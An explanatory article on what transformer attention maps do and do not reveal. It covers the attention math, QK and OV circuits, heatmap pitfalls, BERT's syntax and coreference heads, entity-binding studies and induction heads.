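# What attention patterns do and do not show about information flow in transformers

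## What is an attention pattern?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into a sequence of small pieces and represents each piece as a vector, a list of numbers. It updates these vectors layer by layer and uses the final ones to predict what comes next. Information passes from one piece to another in the attention layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head combines information from different pieces in proportions that it computes for each input. An attention pattern, or attention map, is the full table of those proportions for one head on one input.

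*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the transformer, suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable. It included examples of heads that appeared to follow the grammar or meaning of a sentence. Many people have since read attention patterns as pictures of information flow. For example, if a head gives the word "it" a large weight on "dog", the model seems to be working out what the pronoun refers to. How far we can trust such a reading depends on what the weights represent and what the rest of the model does.

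### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with a numbered position. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the model also needs some information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each embedding, but many later models build position into the attention computation instead.

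The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the usual design, each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network, the MLP. Each part reads the vector at a position, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

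In a standard transformer, only the attention heads carry information between positions, because the MLP works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has no layers. Such a model can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it predicts the next token from the current one alone, so nothing earlier in the text can affect its prediction.

### Scores, weights and the head's output

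Write x_i for the residual stream at position i. (Models rescale the stream before a head reads it, a step that the equations here leave out.) The head multiplies x_i by three matrices learned in training and so obtains a query, q_i = x_i W_Q, a key, k_i = x_i W_K, and a value, v_i = x_i W_V. The attention score measures how well the query at the reading position i matches the key at a source position j:

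s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. The original transformer had a stream of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, with d = 64 in each head. Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a moderate range. If the entries of two vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores would slow training.

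The softmax function then converts the scores in each row into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

A model that generates text from left to right must not use tokens that come later. The whole text is present during training, so a causal mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. The exponential of that score is zero, so the position gets zero attention weight. BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads in both directions, has no causal mask.

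Suppose the prompt is "Rainy Paris streets", with one token per word, and the head at "streets" gives scores of 3.0 for "Paris", 1.75 for "Rainy" and 1.05 for "streets". The exponentials of these scores are about 20.1, 5.8 and 2.9, which add up to about 28.7. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

Two properties of the softmax matter for anyone who reads the result. Adding the same amount to all three scores changes nothing, so a weight of 0.70 means that "Paris" matched better than its competitors and leaves open whether it matched well. And the weights depend on one another. If the score for "Paris" rises from 3.0 to 4.0, the weight on "Rainy" falls from 0.20 to 0.09, although nothing about "Rainy" has changed. (Terminology varies: some authors also use "attention score" for the number after the softmax.)

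Finally the head uses the weights to mix the values, and an output matrix W_O maps the mixture back to the width of the stream:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij x_j W_V W_O

The head adds o_i to the residual stream at position i. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) calls x_j W_V W_O the projected value vector, which is what position j would contribute if it received all the weight. In the example, the head adds 0.70 times the vector from "Paris", 0.20 times the one from "Rainy" and 0.10 times the one from "streets".

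Textbooks usually present the last step differently. They join the results of all heads end to end and multiply them by one large output matrix. The two forms are equivalent, because one can cut the large matrix into a block for each head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, argues that the textbook form comes from the need to compute efficiently and hides how separate the heads are. He calls the projected value vector a "message"; attention maps don't show this part of attention.

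### Where a head reads and what it writes

The equation for o_i has two parts, which share the input x but no learned matrices. W_Q and W_K form what Elhage and colleagues call the QK circuit, which produces the weights a_ij and so determines where the head reads. An attention pattern is the output of this circuit alone. W_V and W_O form the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes from the positions it reads.

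Elhage and colleagues describe running a model twice to show that the separation is more than notation. The first run is used to record every attention pattern. In the second, the model is forced to use those recorded patterns, whatever its queries and keys. If the model has only attention layers, its final scores are then a linear function of the input tokens, because freezing the QK side leaves only multiplication by fixed matrices.

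The split also limits what a single head can do. In the one-layer models that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, a head can attend from "in" to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind", or from "at" to "keep" and raise the probability of "bay". But the OV circuit writes the same output for "keep" whichever word attends to it, so the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. They frequently found such errors in trained heads. For the same reason, two cells of equal weight in an attention map represent the same contribution if they are in the same column, but can represent entirely different ones if they are in the same row.

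The OV circuit is also narrow, so a head can pass on only a small part of what is present at the source. In the original transformer, a value has 64 entries and the residual stream has 512.

### How to read a heatmap

A heatmap draws the table as a grid of coloured cells. Usually each row belongs to a reading position and each column to a source position, though some programs swap the two. For the three-word prompt, with invented values in the second row, the numbers behind the colours might be these:

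| Reading position | Rainy | Paris | streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy | 1.00 | masked | masked |
| Paris | 0.55 | 0.45 | masked |
| streets | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Each row shows the weights in one position's mixture, which always add up to 1, but columns have no fixed total. The "Rainy" column adds up to 1.75 and the "Paris" column to only 1.15, partly because "Rainy" is available to every row and is the only option in the first. Ranking tokens by importance using column totals therefore favours early tokens regardless of the text's content. Colour can be similarly misleading in the lower rows of a long map. An even spread gives each source 0.33 in the third row but 0.001 in the thousandth, so a pale cell of 0.05 near the bottom may be fifty times the even share.

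Some shapes are easy to recognise. A bright diagonal means that positions attend to themselves, and a line one step below it means that each position attends to the one before. A vertical stripe marks a position that receives weight from almost all positions. When this happens regardless of the text, researchers call the position an attention sink.

A single input produces many attention maps. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, counts 24 × 16 = 384 for BERT-Large, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by present standards, has 12 layers of 12 heads and so produces 144. For a prompt of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens, each of those maps has about 525,000 unmasked cells, for a total of about 75 million weights.

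Display tools cope with this by leaving things out. Vig's tool, BertViz, can draw the tokens in two columns joined by lines, with thickness showing weight and colour showing the head. This is clear for one head, but the lines of several heads run together, and thin lines vanish even where hundreds of them add up to most of the weight. A second view shows thumbnails of every head in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Users can spot shapes in it but must enlarge a thumbnail to see which tokens produce them. A third view shows the entries of a single head's queries and keys. In one GPT-2 head whose weights faded with distance, Vig found nearly identical queries at every position after the first. Vig concluded that the pattern hardly depended on the content of the text, something a line drawing of one sentence doesn't show.

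Averaging over heads loses more information. If one head puts all its weight on "Rainy" and another puts all its weight on "Paris", the average map shows 0.5 on each, a pattern that neither head has. Vaswani and colleagues gave each layer several heads because averaging within a single head mixes different kinds of information, and averaging the maps across heads mixes them again.

Most displays also cover one input at a time. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead plots the queries and keys from many sentences as points in one space, arranged so that a query tends to lie near the keys to which it gives high weight. The tool can show all 144 heads of a model side by side, but it covers only the weights, and the paper leaves the information that flows between positions to future work. Vig likewise listed value vectors among the things to add later. Elhage and colleagues partly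 account for them in a display that multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector at the source.

### When there is no map

Fast software for running models often never stores the full table of attention weights. A standard implementation writes out the scores and then the weights for all pairs of positions, and for long texts, moving this data to and from the graphics processor's main memory takes longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by processing the keys and values in blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. For each row, the program keeps a running maximum and a running sum of exponentials, which are enough to rescale the partial result as it processes further blocks. The method computes ordinary attention without approximation. In the paper's test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, memory traffic fell from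 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

Anyone with an open model can recover the lost attention weights by switching to a slower implementation or recomputing them from the queries and keys. Keeping them takes up the storage that the fast method saved. At 100,000 tokens, the table for a single head has ten billion cells. With closed models, outsiders normally receive only text and no internal values, so they cannot draw an attention map. Sometimes they do not even know what kind of layers the model has. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 59 documented releases, lists an architecture as undisclosed where its makers published too little about it.

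Other layers have no softmax table to recover. Linear attention summarizes the preceding text in a running state of fixed size. In the simplest version, the layer adds the product of each new key and value to a matrix, then multiplies that matrix by the query. State-space layers also keep a running state, but their updates are derived from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Tan and colleagues note that in both cases the model doesn't store past tokens individually, so it can't retrieve them separately. An analyst can sometimes derive an implied table of influences between tokens, but its entries can be negative and need not add up to 1, so it can't be read like a softmax heatmap.

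*SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01, Nemotron-H, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear among released models that use linear attention, generally in hybrids with some softmax layers. *FG²-GDN* (2026) follows Kimi Linear's arrangement, in which three linear layers precede each softmax layer. With that arrangement, a model with BERT-Large's 24 layers and 16 heads per layer would have only six softmax layers, and so 96 attention maps instead of 384. Information could also move between positions in the other 18 layers, and none of the maps would show it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) compares 24-layer research models that range from full attention in every layer to full attention in none.

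Softmax attention is still in use, however. Tan and colleagues also compared 11 high-performing open-weight models as of September 2026 and found that explicit retrieval of past tokens still plays a part in them. Some of these models use sparse attention, in which a selection step picks a subset of tokens and the softmax usually runs only over that subset. A blank cell in such a map can mean that the selection step excluded the token, rather than that the softmax gave it little weight. For a current open model, an analyst should check the layer types before treating a set of maps as complete.

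### What a weight leaves open

The weight of 0.70 from "streets" to "Paris" means that the head scaled the projected value vector from "Paris" by 0.70 and added it to the residual stream at "streets". If the head is in the middle of a deep model, that vector might carry the identity of the city, only the fact that the word is a proper noun, or very little information. The attention map looks the same in each case because it is computed without the OV circuit.

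An attention pattern doesn't show where information first came from. Each column is labeled with the word at one position, but by the middle layers the stream at that position also holds information from other positions. An earlier head may have copied "Rainy" into the stream at "Paris", so a later head that attends to "Paris" could be reading the weather.

The attention weight of 0.70 doesn't show whether the model used what the head wrote to the residual stream, because the softmax computes the weight before any later layer runs. Later layers read only certain directions of the stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove what earlier ones wrote.

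## Do attention heads follow grammar and coreference?

In some of BERT's heads, the attention pattern for a sentence resembles a linguist's diagram of its grammar. A few striking examples are weak evidence that heads follow grammar. BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps per sentence, and some will look meaningful by chance. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the resemblance instead of relying on examples.

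### Heads as untrained classifiers

Clark and colleagues treated every head as a classifier that needs no training. For each word, the head's prediction is the other word that receives the largest attention weight from that word. They ignored the special tokens that BERT adds around each text. About 8% of the words in their data span several tokens, so they summed the weights going to a word's tokens and averaged the weights coming from them, which keeps the total attention from each word at 1.

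They scored the answers against dependency trees for Wall Street Journal text. In a dependency tree, every word but one depends on another word, its governor. In "She read the book", "book" depends on "read" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "book" as its determiner. (Linguists also call the governor a "head", which has nothing to do with attention heads.) For comparison, they used a rule that always names the word at a fixed distance, such as two words to the left. These are some of their results, where 8-10 means head 10 in layer 8:

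| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy (%) | Best fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | read the *book* | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | *the* book | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object of a preposition | in the *house* | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Subject | *she* read | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Noun modifying a noun | *stock* market | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Verb particle | give *up* | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
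| All relations | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

The last column makes some of the scores less impressive. Head 6-7 has the highest accuracy, but a particle such as "up" nearly always comes right after its verb, so always picking the previous word scores 91.4%. On nouns that modify nouns, head 4-10 does no better than a fixed distance. The evidence is much stronger for direct objects, where head 8-10 beats the best fixed distance by 46.8 points. Articles and adjectives often come between a verb and its object, so the distance varies.

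Even there, the fixed-distance baseline is weak. A rule that picks the nearest verb to the left would probably do far better than any fixed distance, without using the concept of an object. So the figures show that head 8-10 follows something more than distance, but we can't tell from them whether it follows the grammatical relation itself.

Choosing the best of 144 heads also inflates the scores. Clark and colleagues tested attention in both directions between dependent and governor, so each row of the table reports the best of 288 candidates. Suppose every candidate had a true accuracy of 40% and the text held 1,000 examples of the relation. Each measured score would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the best of 288 independent scores would be roughly 4 points too high. Chance could therefore easily produce a lead of 0.2 points, but not one of 46.8.

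Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a control that tests the effect of selection directly. They applied the largest-weight method to BERT-large's 384 heads and to those of a copy with random weights. The best head for direct objects scored 86.4% in the trained model and 12.9% in the random one, while the best fixed distance scored 40.5%. Searching through hundreds of heads can't produce such a result by itself. For adjectives that modify nouns, the lead over a fixed distance was much smaller, at 84.0% against 78.7%. (They ignored the direction of each link, which makes the task a little easier.)

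However, the search uses the linguistic labels to pick the highest-scoring head, so it shows only that some head follows direct objects. It doesn't show that BERT's heads in general follow grammar, or even that following direct objects is all that head 8-10 does. In that head, words other than nouns mostly attend to a separator token, and the scoring ignores separators.

### From single relations to whole sentences

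No single head comes close to parsing a sentence. The best head that Clark and colleagues found identifies the correct governor for 34.5% of words, while always choosing the next word is correct for 26.3%. Htut and colleagues also built complete trees by extracting from each attention map the tree whose links have the largest total weight. Even with the correct root supplied, these trees were only slightly better than a chain in which each word depends on its neighbour.

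They also tested RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture and more training. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, yet its best head for direct objects scored only 69.3%, and its best head for determiners scored 74.4%, compared with 96.3% for BERT's. The match between single heads and grammatical labels is therefore a poor guide to how well a model handles language.

Grammatical information may instead be spread over many heads. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that takes another model's internal values as input and learns to predict a label from them. Their simplest probe gives each head k two learned numbers, w_k and u_k, one for each direction of attention. It then estimates the probability that word i governs word j:

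p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σ_k ( w_k a^k_ij + u_k a^k_ji ) )

Here a^k_ij is head k's attention weight from word i to word j. Training adjusts only the 288 numbers and leaves BERT fixed. This probe found the right governor for 61% of words.

A larger probe reached 77%, the figure people usually quote. It weights each head according to the two words in question, which are represented by GloVe vectors (pretrained word vectors from outside BERT). For "the" and "cat", for example, it can give more weight to the head that specializes in determiners. The 77% therefore measures attention maps and word identities together. Word vectors and distances without any attention gave 58%, and the larger probe scored only 30% on maps from a BERT with mostly random weights. The trained maps clearly add something, but much of the score can be reached without them.

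Other probes over attention maps have also done well. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes one that used the attention weights between two words from every head in every layer. It was 85.8% accurate at detecting whether a dependency linked the words and 71.9% accurate at identifying the type of dependency.

The two BERT papers draw nearly opposite conclusions from such results. An earlier probe, which used BERT's vectors instead of its maps, had scored 80 on a slightly different measure. Clark and colleagues took the similar scores to suggest that the vectors hold little syntactic information beyond what is in the maps. Htut and colleagues concluded that attention weights may reveal little of the syntax that BERT has learned. Much of the disagreement comes from method, since Clark and colleagues trained a combination of all heads and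 Htut and colleagues examined heads one at a time. The maps contain a good deal of grammar, but extracting it takes training on labelled examples, which a person looking at one heatmap has not had.

### Pronouns and their antecedents

Coreference is the relation between expressions that refer to the same thing, such as a pronoun and its antecedent, the earlier noun it stands for. These links are usually longer than syntactic ones, so fixed distances are of little use for finding antecedents. Clark and colleagues measured how often a mention's largest attention weight fell on one of its antecedents. For head 5-4, this happened 65% of the time. Choosing the nearest other mention was correct 27% of the time, and choosing the nearest one with the same main word was correct 52% of the time. A short list of hand-written rules that also checked agreement in number, gender and person reached 69%.

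Head 5-4 therefore does more than match repeated words, though simple rules still perform better. It outperformed word matching most on mentions based on common nouns, scoring 58% against 40%. Clark and colleagues suggest the head may be able to match synonyms.

*Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues, 2018) had earlier reported a similar pattern in a system built to use the previous sentence as context when translating film subtitles from English into Russian. Russian nouns have grammatical gender, so the right translation of "it" depends on the noun it refers to. Information from the context sentence could enter the translation through only one attention layer, which ruled out other routes.

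Voita and colleagues first compared the attention weights with the antecedents chosen by CoreNLP, a standard language-analysis program. For "it", the largest weight agreed with CoreNLP 69% of the time, but so did a random noun from the context sentence, and the last noun agreed 72% of the time. Most context sentences contained only one noun, so any rule that picks a noun would agree with CoreNLP on them. On sentences with several nouns, attention agreed 58% of the time, the last noun 52% and a random noun 40%. On examples where human judges had marked the antecedent, attention was right 72% of the time, CoreNLP 77% and the last noun 54%.

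They also checked the translations using BLEU, a score for overlap with a human translation. Adding the previous sentence raised the score from 29.5 to 30.1, while adding a random sentence instead raised it only to 29.7. The gain from the previous sentence was 4.8 points where the Russian translation of "it" was feminine and only 0.3 where it was masculine, the gender the system tended to guess without context. This is what we would expect if the system took the antecedent's gender from the context.

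The experiment is better evidence that the model uses context than any comparison with labels, but it replaced entire context sentences and never removed the link between "it" and one noun. The amount of attention was also an unreliable guide to usefulness. The model gave disproportionately high weight to context when translating short sentences, yet those translations did not improve disproportionately.

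### How newer models look up the right entity

Recent work on models that generate text studies a related problem, which is how a model connects a name to its attributes. Researchers call this connection binding. For example, a prompt might state that Ann loves pie and Pete loves jam, then ask what Ann loves. An attention map might show the last position attending to "pie", which looks like a successful lookup. Kadem and Zheng (2026) argue in their survey, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that such a map supplies a hypothesis, which researchers then have to test by changing the model's internal values.

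In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. The question is what one character believes a container holds. For example, the drinks might be beer and then coffee, with "coffee" as the answer. A second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and uses new drinks, so that the answer, "tea", is the drink mentioned first. The researchers then used activation patching, copying the residual stream at the last position from the second run into the first, one layer at a time.

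Copying from layers after 56 made the model answer "tea", so the answer was already in the stream. Copying from layers 34 to 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the copied vector must have carried something like "the drink mentioned first" rather than the word "tea", and later layers looked up that drink in the original story. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories.

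Prakash and colleagues call this process a lookback. Earlier layers write a marker of order into the residual stream at the drink (the address) and a matching marker at the last position (the pointer). A later head forms its query from the pointer and its key from the address. The two match, so the head attends to the drink and its OV circuit copies the word to the last position. An attention map would show only the last step, as a link from the end of the prompt to "coffee". That link would look much the same if the model had searched for the character's name instead.

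Order was only part of the explanation. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) designed pairs of prompts in which different lookup methods lead to different answers. The first prompt might be "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", with a question about Tim. In the second prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. They copied the stream at the last position from the second run into the first, as before. The model should answer "jam" if the copied vector encodes "second in the list", "ale" if it encodes "whatever goes with Ann", and "pie" if it points directly to the word "pie".

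All three effects occurred. With 20 groups of entities in the prompt, order dominated at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model relied mostly on the other two methods. For one small model, Gemma-2-2B, formulas were also tested on how well they predicted the probabilities of the possible answers. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, a formula that used order alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than treating all answers as equally likely, while one that combined the three methods scored 0.95. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In an ordinary run, all three methods lead to the same word, so a bright cell at that word can't show which of them the model used.

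Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, changed the attention patterns directly. In their prompts, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, the contents are swapped, and the model must state what Box R contains now. They took the patterns of one group of heads from a prompt that listed the boxes in a different order and imposed them on the original run at the last position. In Gemma2-9B, this raised the score of the wrong answer, "rabbit", by 6.79. As a control, they imposed patterns from a prompt that differed only in its objects, and the new object's score rose by only 0.26. This suggests that the patterns of these heads helped determine where the model retrieved its answer from.

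Those heads read the result of the swap rather than retrieving the object. Their output then shapes the queries of a later group, which attends to the object. Searching the attention maps for a link to the word "sock" would reveal the later group but miss the heads that shape its queries. Oh and Demberg found both groups by intervention. Their final circuit had 38 of the model's 672 heads. With the other heads disabled, it reached 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

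Attention to the right word may also not be enough by itself. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, asked Qwen3-8B to repeat a name from its prompt. They stopped every other word in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the last position attend to it. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the name, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong name or no name at all. In those two templates, the last position's attention to the name had fallen sharply in the late layers, and restoring it brought back the right person almost every time. So the last position's attention to the name depended on other words' attention to it, which appears in rows of the attention map that a reader would have little reason to inspect.

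### Available information and used information

A model can hold a piece of information that it doesn't use for a given task. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience, and trained a probe on the residual stream at the end of each sentence. The probe could recover both the current character's trait and the previous character's, from largely separate directions in the same vector.

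To answer whether anyone in the story is tall, the model used the copy stored at the tall character's own description. It didn't use the copy at the next character's description, although a linear probe could read the answer there. That second copy did help with questions about order, such as who came after Alice. The limitation seems to affect behaviour too. Open-weight models performed near chance on sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", which force two sets of connections onto one position. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them correctly, so some models may bind entities differently.

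The same distinction applies to heads that match grammatical labels. Head 8-10's accuracy shows that its queries and keys match direct objects to their verbs, at least in text like the test set. This is a discovery about what BERT learned, because nobody trained it to parse. Clark and colleagues claim no more than that. They say they wanted to understand what the model had learned rather than explain its predictions, and that a syntactic head would be an important finding even if the model didn't always use it.

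The 86.8% score depends only on where the head's largest attention weights fall, so it would be the same if the head's output were useless or if another head supplied the same information. To show that BERT uses the link between a verb and its object, researchers would have to change that link and observe the effect on BERT's predictions.

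## How do attention maps reveal copying and long-range retrieval?

Copying is easier to test than grammar because an experimenter can write a prompt in which only copying helps. The prompt contains the same sequence of a few dozen random tokens twice. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict random tokens, but when the sequence repeats, the model can copy the next token from its first occurrence. Elhage and colleagues used repeated random sequences to test their account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it.

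### The stripe on repeated random tokens

In the prompt "lamp seven blue oak lamp seven blue oak", when an induction head reaches the second "lamp" in position 5, it attends to "seven" in position 2, because "seven" followed the first "lamp". At the second "seven", it attends to "blue" in position 3. Each bright cell is three positions back, so the heatmap shows a stripe parallel to the diagonal and three steps below it. When a prompt repeats a sequence of n tokens back to back, the stripe lies n − 1 steps below the diagonal.

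During the first copy, the current token has no earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues observed that induction heads then attend to the first token, which in their models was a special start marker. An induction head's map therefore tends to have a vertical stripe in its upper half and a slanted stripe in its lower half.

The slanted stripe is easy to misread by one cell. Some heads attend from a token to its own earlier copy, here from "lamp" to "lamp", which gives a stripe four steps below the diagonal. Such a head detects the repetition but doesn't attend to the token after the earlier copy. When a sequence of 50 random tokens is repeated, the stripe for attention to the earlier copy lies 50 steps down and the stripe for attention to the token after it lies 49 steps down. The two look identical on a screen, so computing the offset is safer than judging it by eye.

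Random tokens also rule out attention that merely reflects which words usually go together. In an ordinary story, a head might attend from "Mrs" to an earlier surname because surnames tend to follow "Mrs", regardless of what followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for defining induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences.

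### How two heads produce the stripe

The head with the stripe depends on another head in an earlier layer. In the example, the computation runs as follows:

1. In the earlier layer, a head that always attends to the previous token reads "lamp" from the position of "seven". It writes a mark into the residual stream at "seven" that identifies the preceding token as "lamp".
2. In the later layer, the induction head computes its key at "seven" from this mark. It computes its query at the second "lamp" from the token "lamp" itself.
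3. The query and the key match, so the head gives most of its weight to "seven".
4. The head's OV circuit copies the identity of "seven" into the stream at the second "lamp", which raises the score of "seven" as the next token.

The word "seven" has almost no influence on the attention weight in step 3, since the match depends on the mark left by "lamp", and matters only in step 4. The bright cell in the "seven" column therefore comes from a match on "lamp", though a reader could mistake it for a match on "seven". Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output.

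A model with one attention layer can't do this. In the first layer, the score between two positions depends only on the tokens at those positions and on where they are, so it can't depend on the word before "seven". Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key one position earlier:

k′_j = σ k_j + (1 − σ) k_{j−1}

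Here σ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns in training. The blend puts information about the preceding token into the key without using another head. One-layer models with this change became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Ordinary one-layer models never made this improvement. Models with two or more layers acquired the ability earlier in training than they do without the change.

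The same stripe can also come from a mechanism that uses positions, which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in GPT-2. An earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and copies its position, 1, into the residual stream. The induction head then forms a query for the next position, 2, and attends there. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream. The induction head's map looks the same under both mechanisms, but the earlier head's map links identical tokens under this one and has a line just below the diagonal under the other.

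### Prefix matching and copying

The stripe is evidence only about the QK circuit. Olsson and colleagues therefore require an induction head to show two properties on repeated random tokens. Prefix matching means that the head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token or of the last few tokens. Copying means that the head's output raises the score of the token it attends to.

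Prefix matching can be read off the attention pattern. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, repeat a sequence r of 50 random tokens and write r′_i for the second occurrence of its i-th token. They then add up the weights in the stripe:

S = Σ_i a(r′_i → r_{i+1})

Yin and Steinhardt divide the sum by the total attention, which puts it between 0 and 1, and average over 1,000 random sequences. They call the result an induction score. A head that gives a weight of 0.8 to the right position every time scores 0.8. The score does not measure what the head writes.

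Measuring copying requires looking at the OV circuit. Elhage and colleagues multiply the embedding matrix, the head's value and output matrices, and the final matrix that produces the next-token scores. The product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives the change in one token's score when the head attends to another, and the diagonal gives each token's effect on its own score. To summarize the table, they check whether its eigenvalues are mostly positive. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination.

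"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" does not treat positive eigenvalues as proof of copying. They show that a head copies on average, but some tokens may be exceptions. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 4) and (−2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet its first token lowers its own score.

Neither the eigenvalue test nor the attention pattern is enough alone. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 were copying heads by the eigenvalue test, but one-layer models have no induction heads. The copying heads attend to tokens that could plausibly come next, whether or not the current token has occurred before. A head may also attend to the right token and then lower that token's score, which researchers call copy suppression.

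### The same heads on ordinary text

Olsson and colleagues also followed three induction heads from a model with 13 billion parameters into less artificial text. All three have a clear stripe on random repeats, but their copying scores vary widely:

| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |

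When a passage repeats a name or a sentence, the literal copying head attends to the word that came next in the earlier occurrence and raises that word's score.

When the prompt contains the same sentence in English, French and German, the translation head attends from the German text to the English or French word whose meaning comes next. The resulting line deviates from a straight diagonal because the languages differ in word order and tokens per word. The head doesn't always raise the score of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further. Its copying score of 0.20 would not capture such an indirect effect.

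The test text for the pattern-matching head contained lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon of a new line, about 65% of the head's attention went to the correct positions in earlier lines of the same type. After "January bird", for instance, the head attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", even though "grey bird" shares a word with the new line.

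Olsson and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why heads that copy random tokens also do this. Such a head may match the current context to something similar and continue by analogy, so that it copies literally when the match is exact. Alternatively, it may copy literally when it works directly from the token embeddings, and behave more abstractly when earlier layers have added abstract information to the residual stream. The researchers could not trace the full mechanism in a model of this size, so both explanations are hypotheses. Either way, the random-token test shows what a head can do, but a head with a perfect stripe may mostly do other things.

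The usual test uses a long random sequence, in which each token normally has one successor. In ordinary text, as *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, words such as "the" and "New" can have many successors within a single text. The rule "attend to whatever followed last time" doesn't determine which successor to pick, and it can pick the wrong one. Olsson and colleagues saw this in the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" is followed by "Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. Their model became worse at predicting "Potter" while its induction heads were forming.

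The test can also miss heads. Olsson and colleagues report that some heads that matched prefixes in real text got abnormally low scores when the random text had no start-of-sequence token.

### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to improve its predictions without changing its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most of it. They measured in-context learning as the model's loss (its prediction error) on the 50th token minus its loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, and induction heads formed in the same short period.

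"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives stronger evidence for small models without MLPs than for large models. Removing one head at a time (ablation) showed that almost all the in-context learning in these small models came from induction heads. The paper reports no ablations for its large models. The evidence there is mainly that induction heads formed around the same time that in-context learning improved, and the paper notes that other mechanisms could have formed in the same period.

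Many people use "in-context learning" to mean a different ability, few-shot learning. Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model answers "slow". The literal induction rule can't produce this answer, because "fast" hasn't occurred before and "slow" isn't in the prompt. Other researchers had found heads whose output, which they called a function vector, represents the task itself, here something like "give the opposite".

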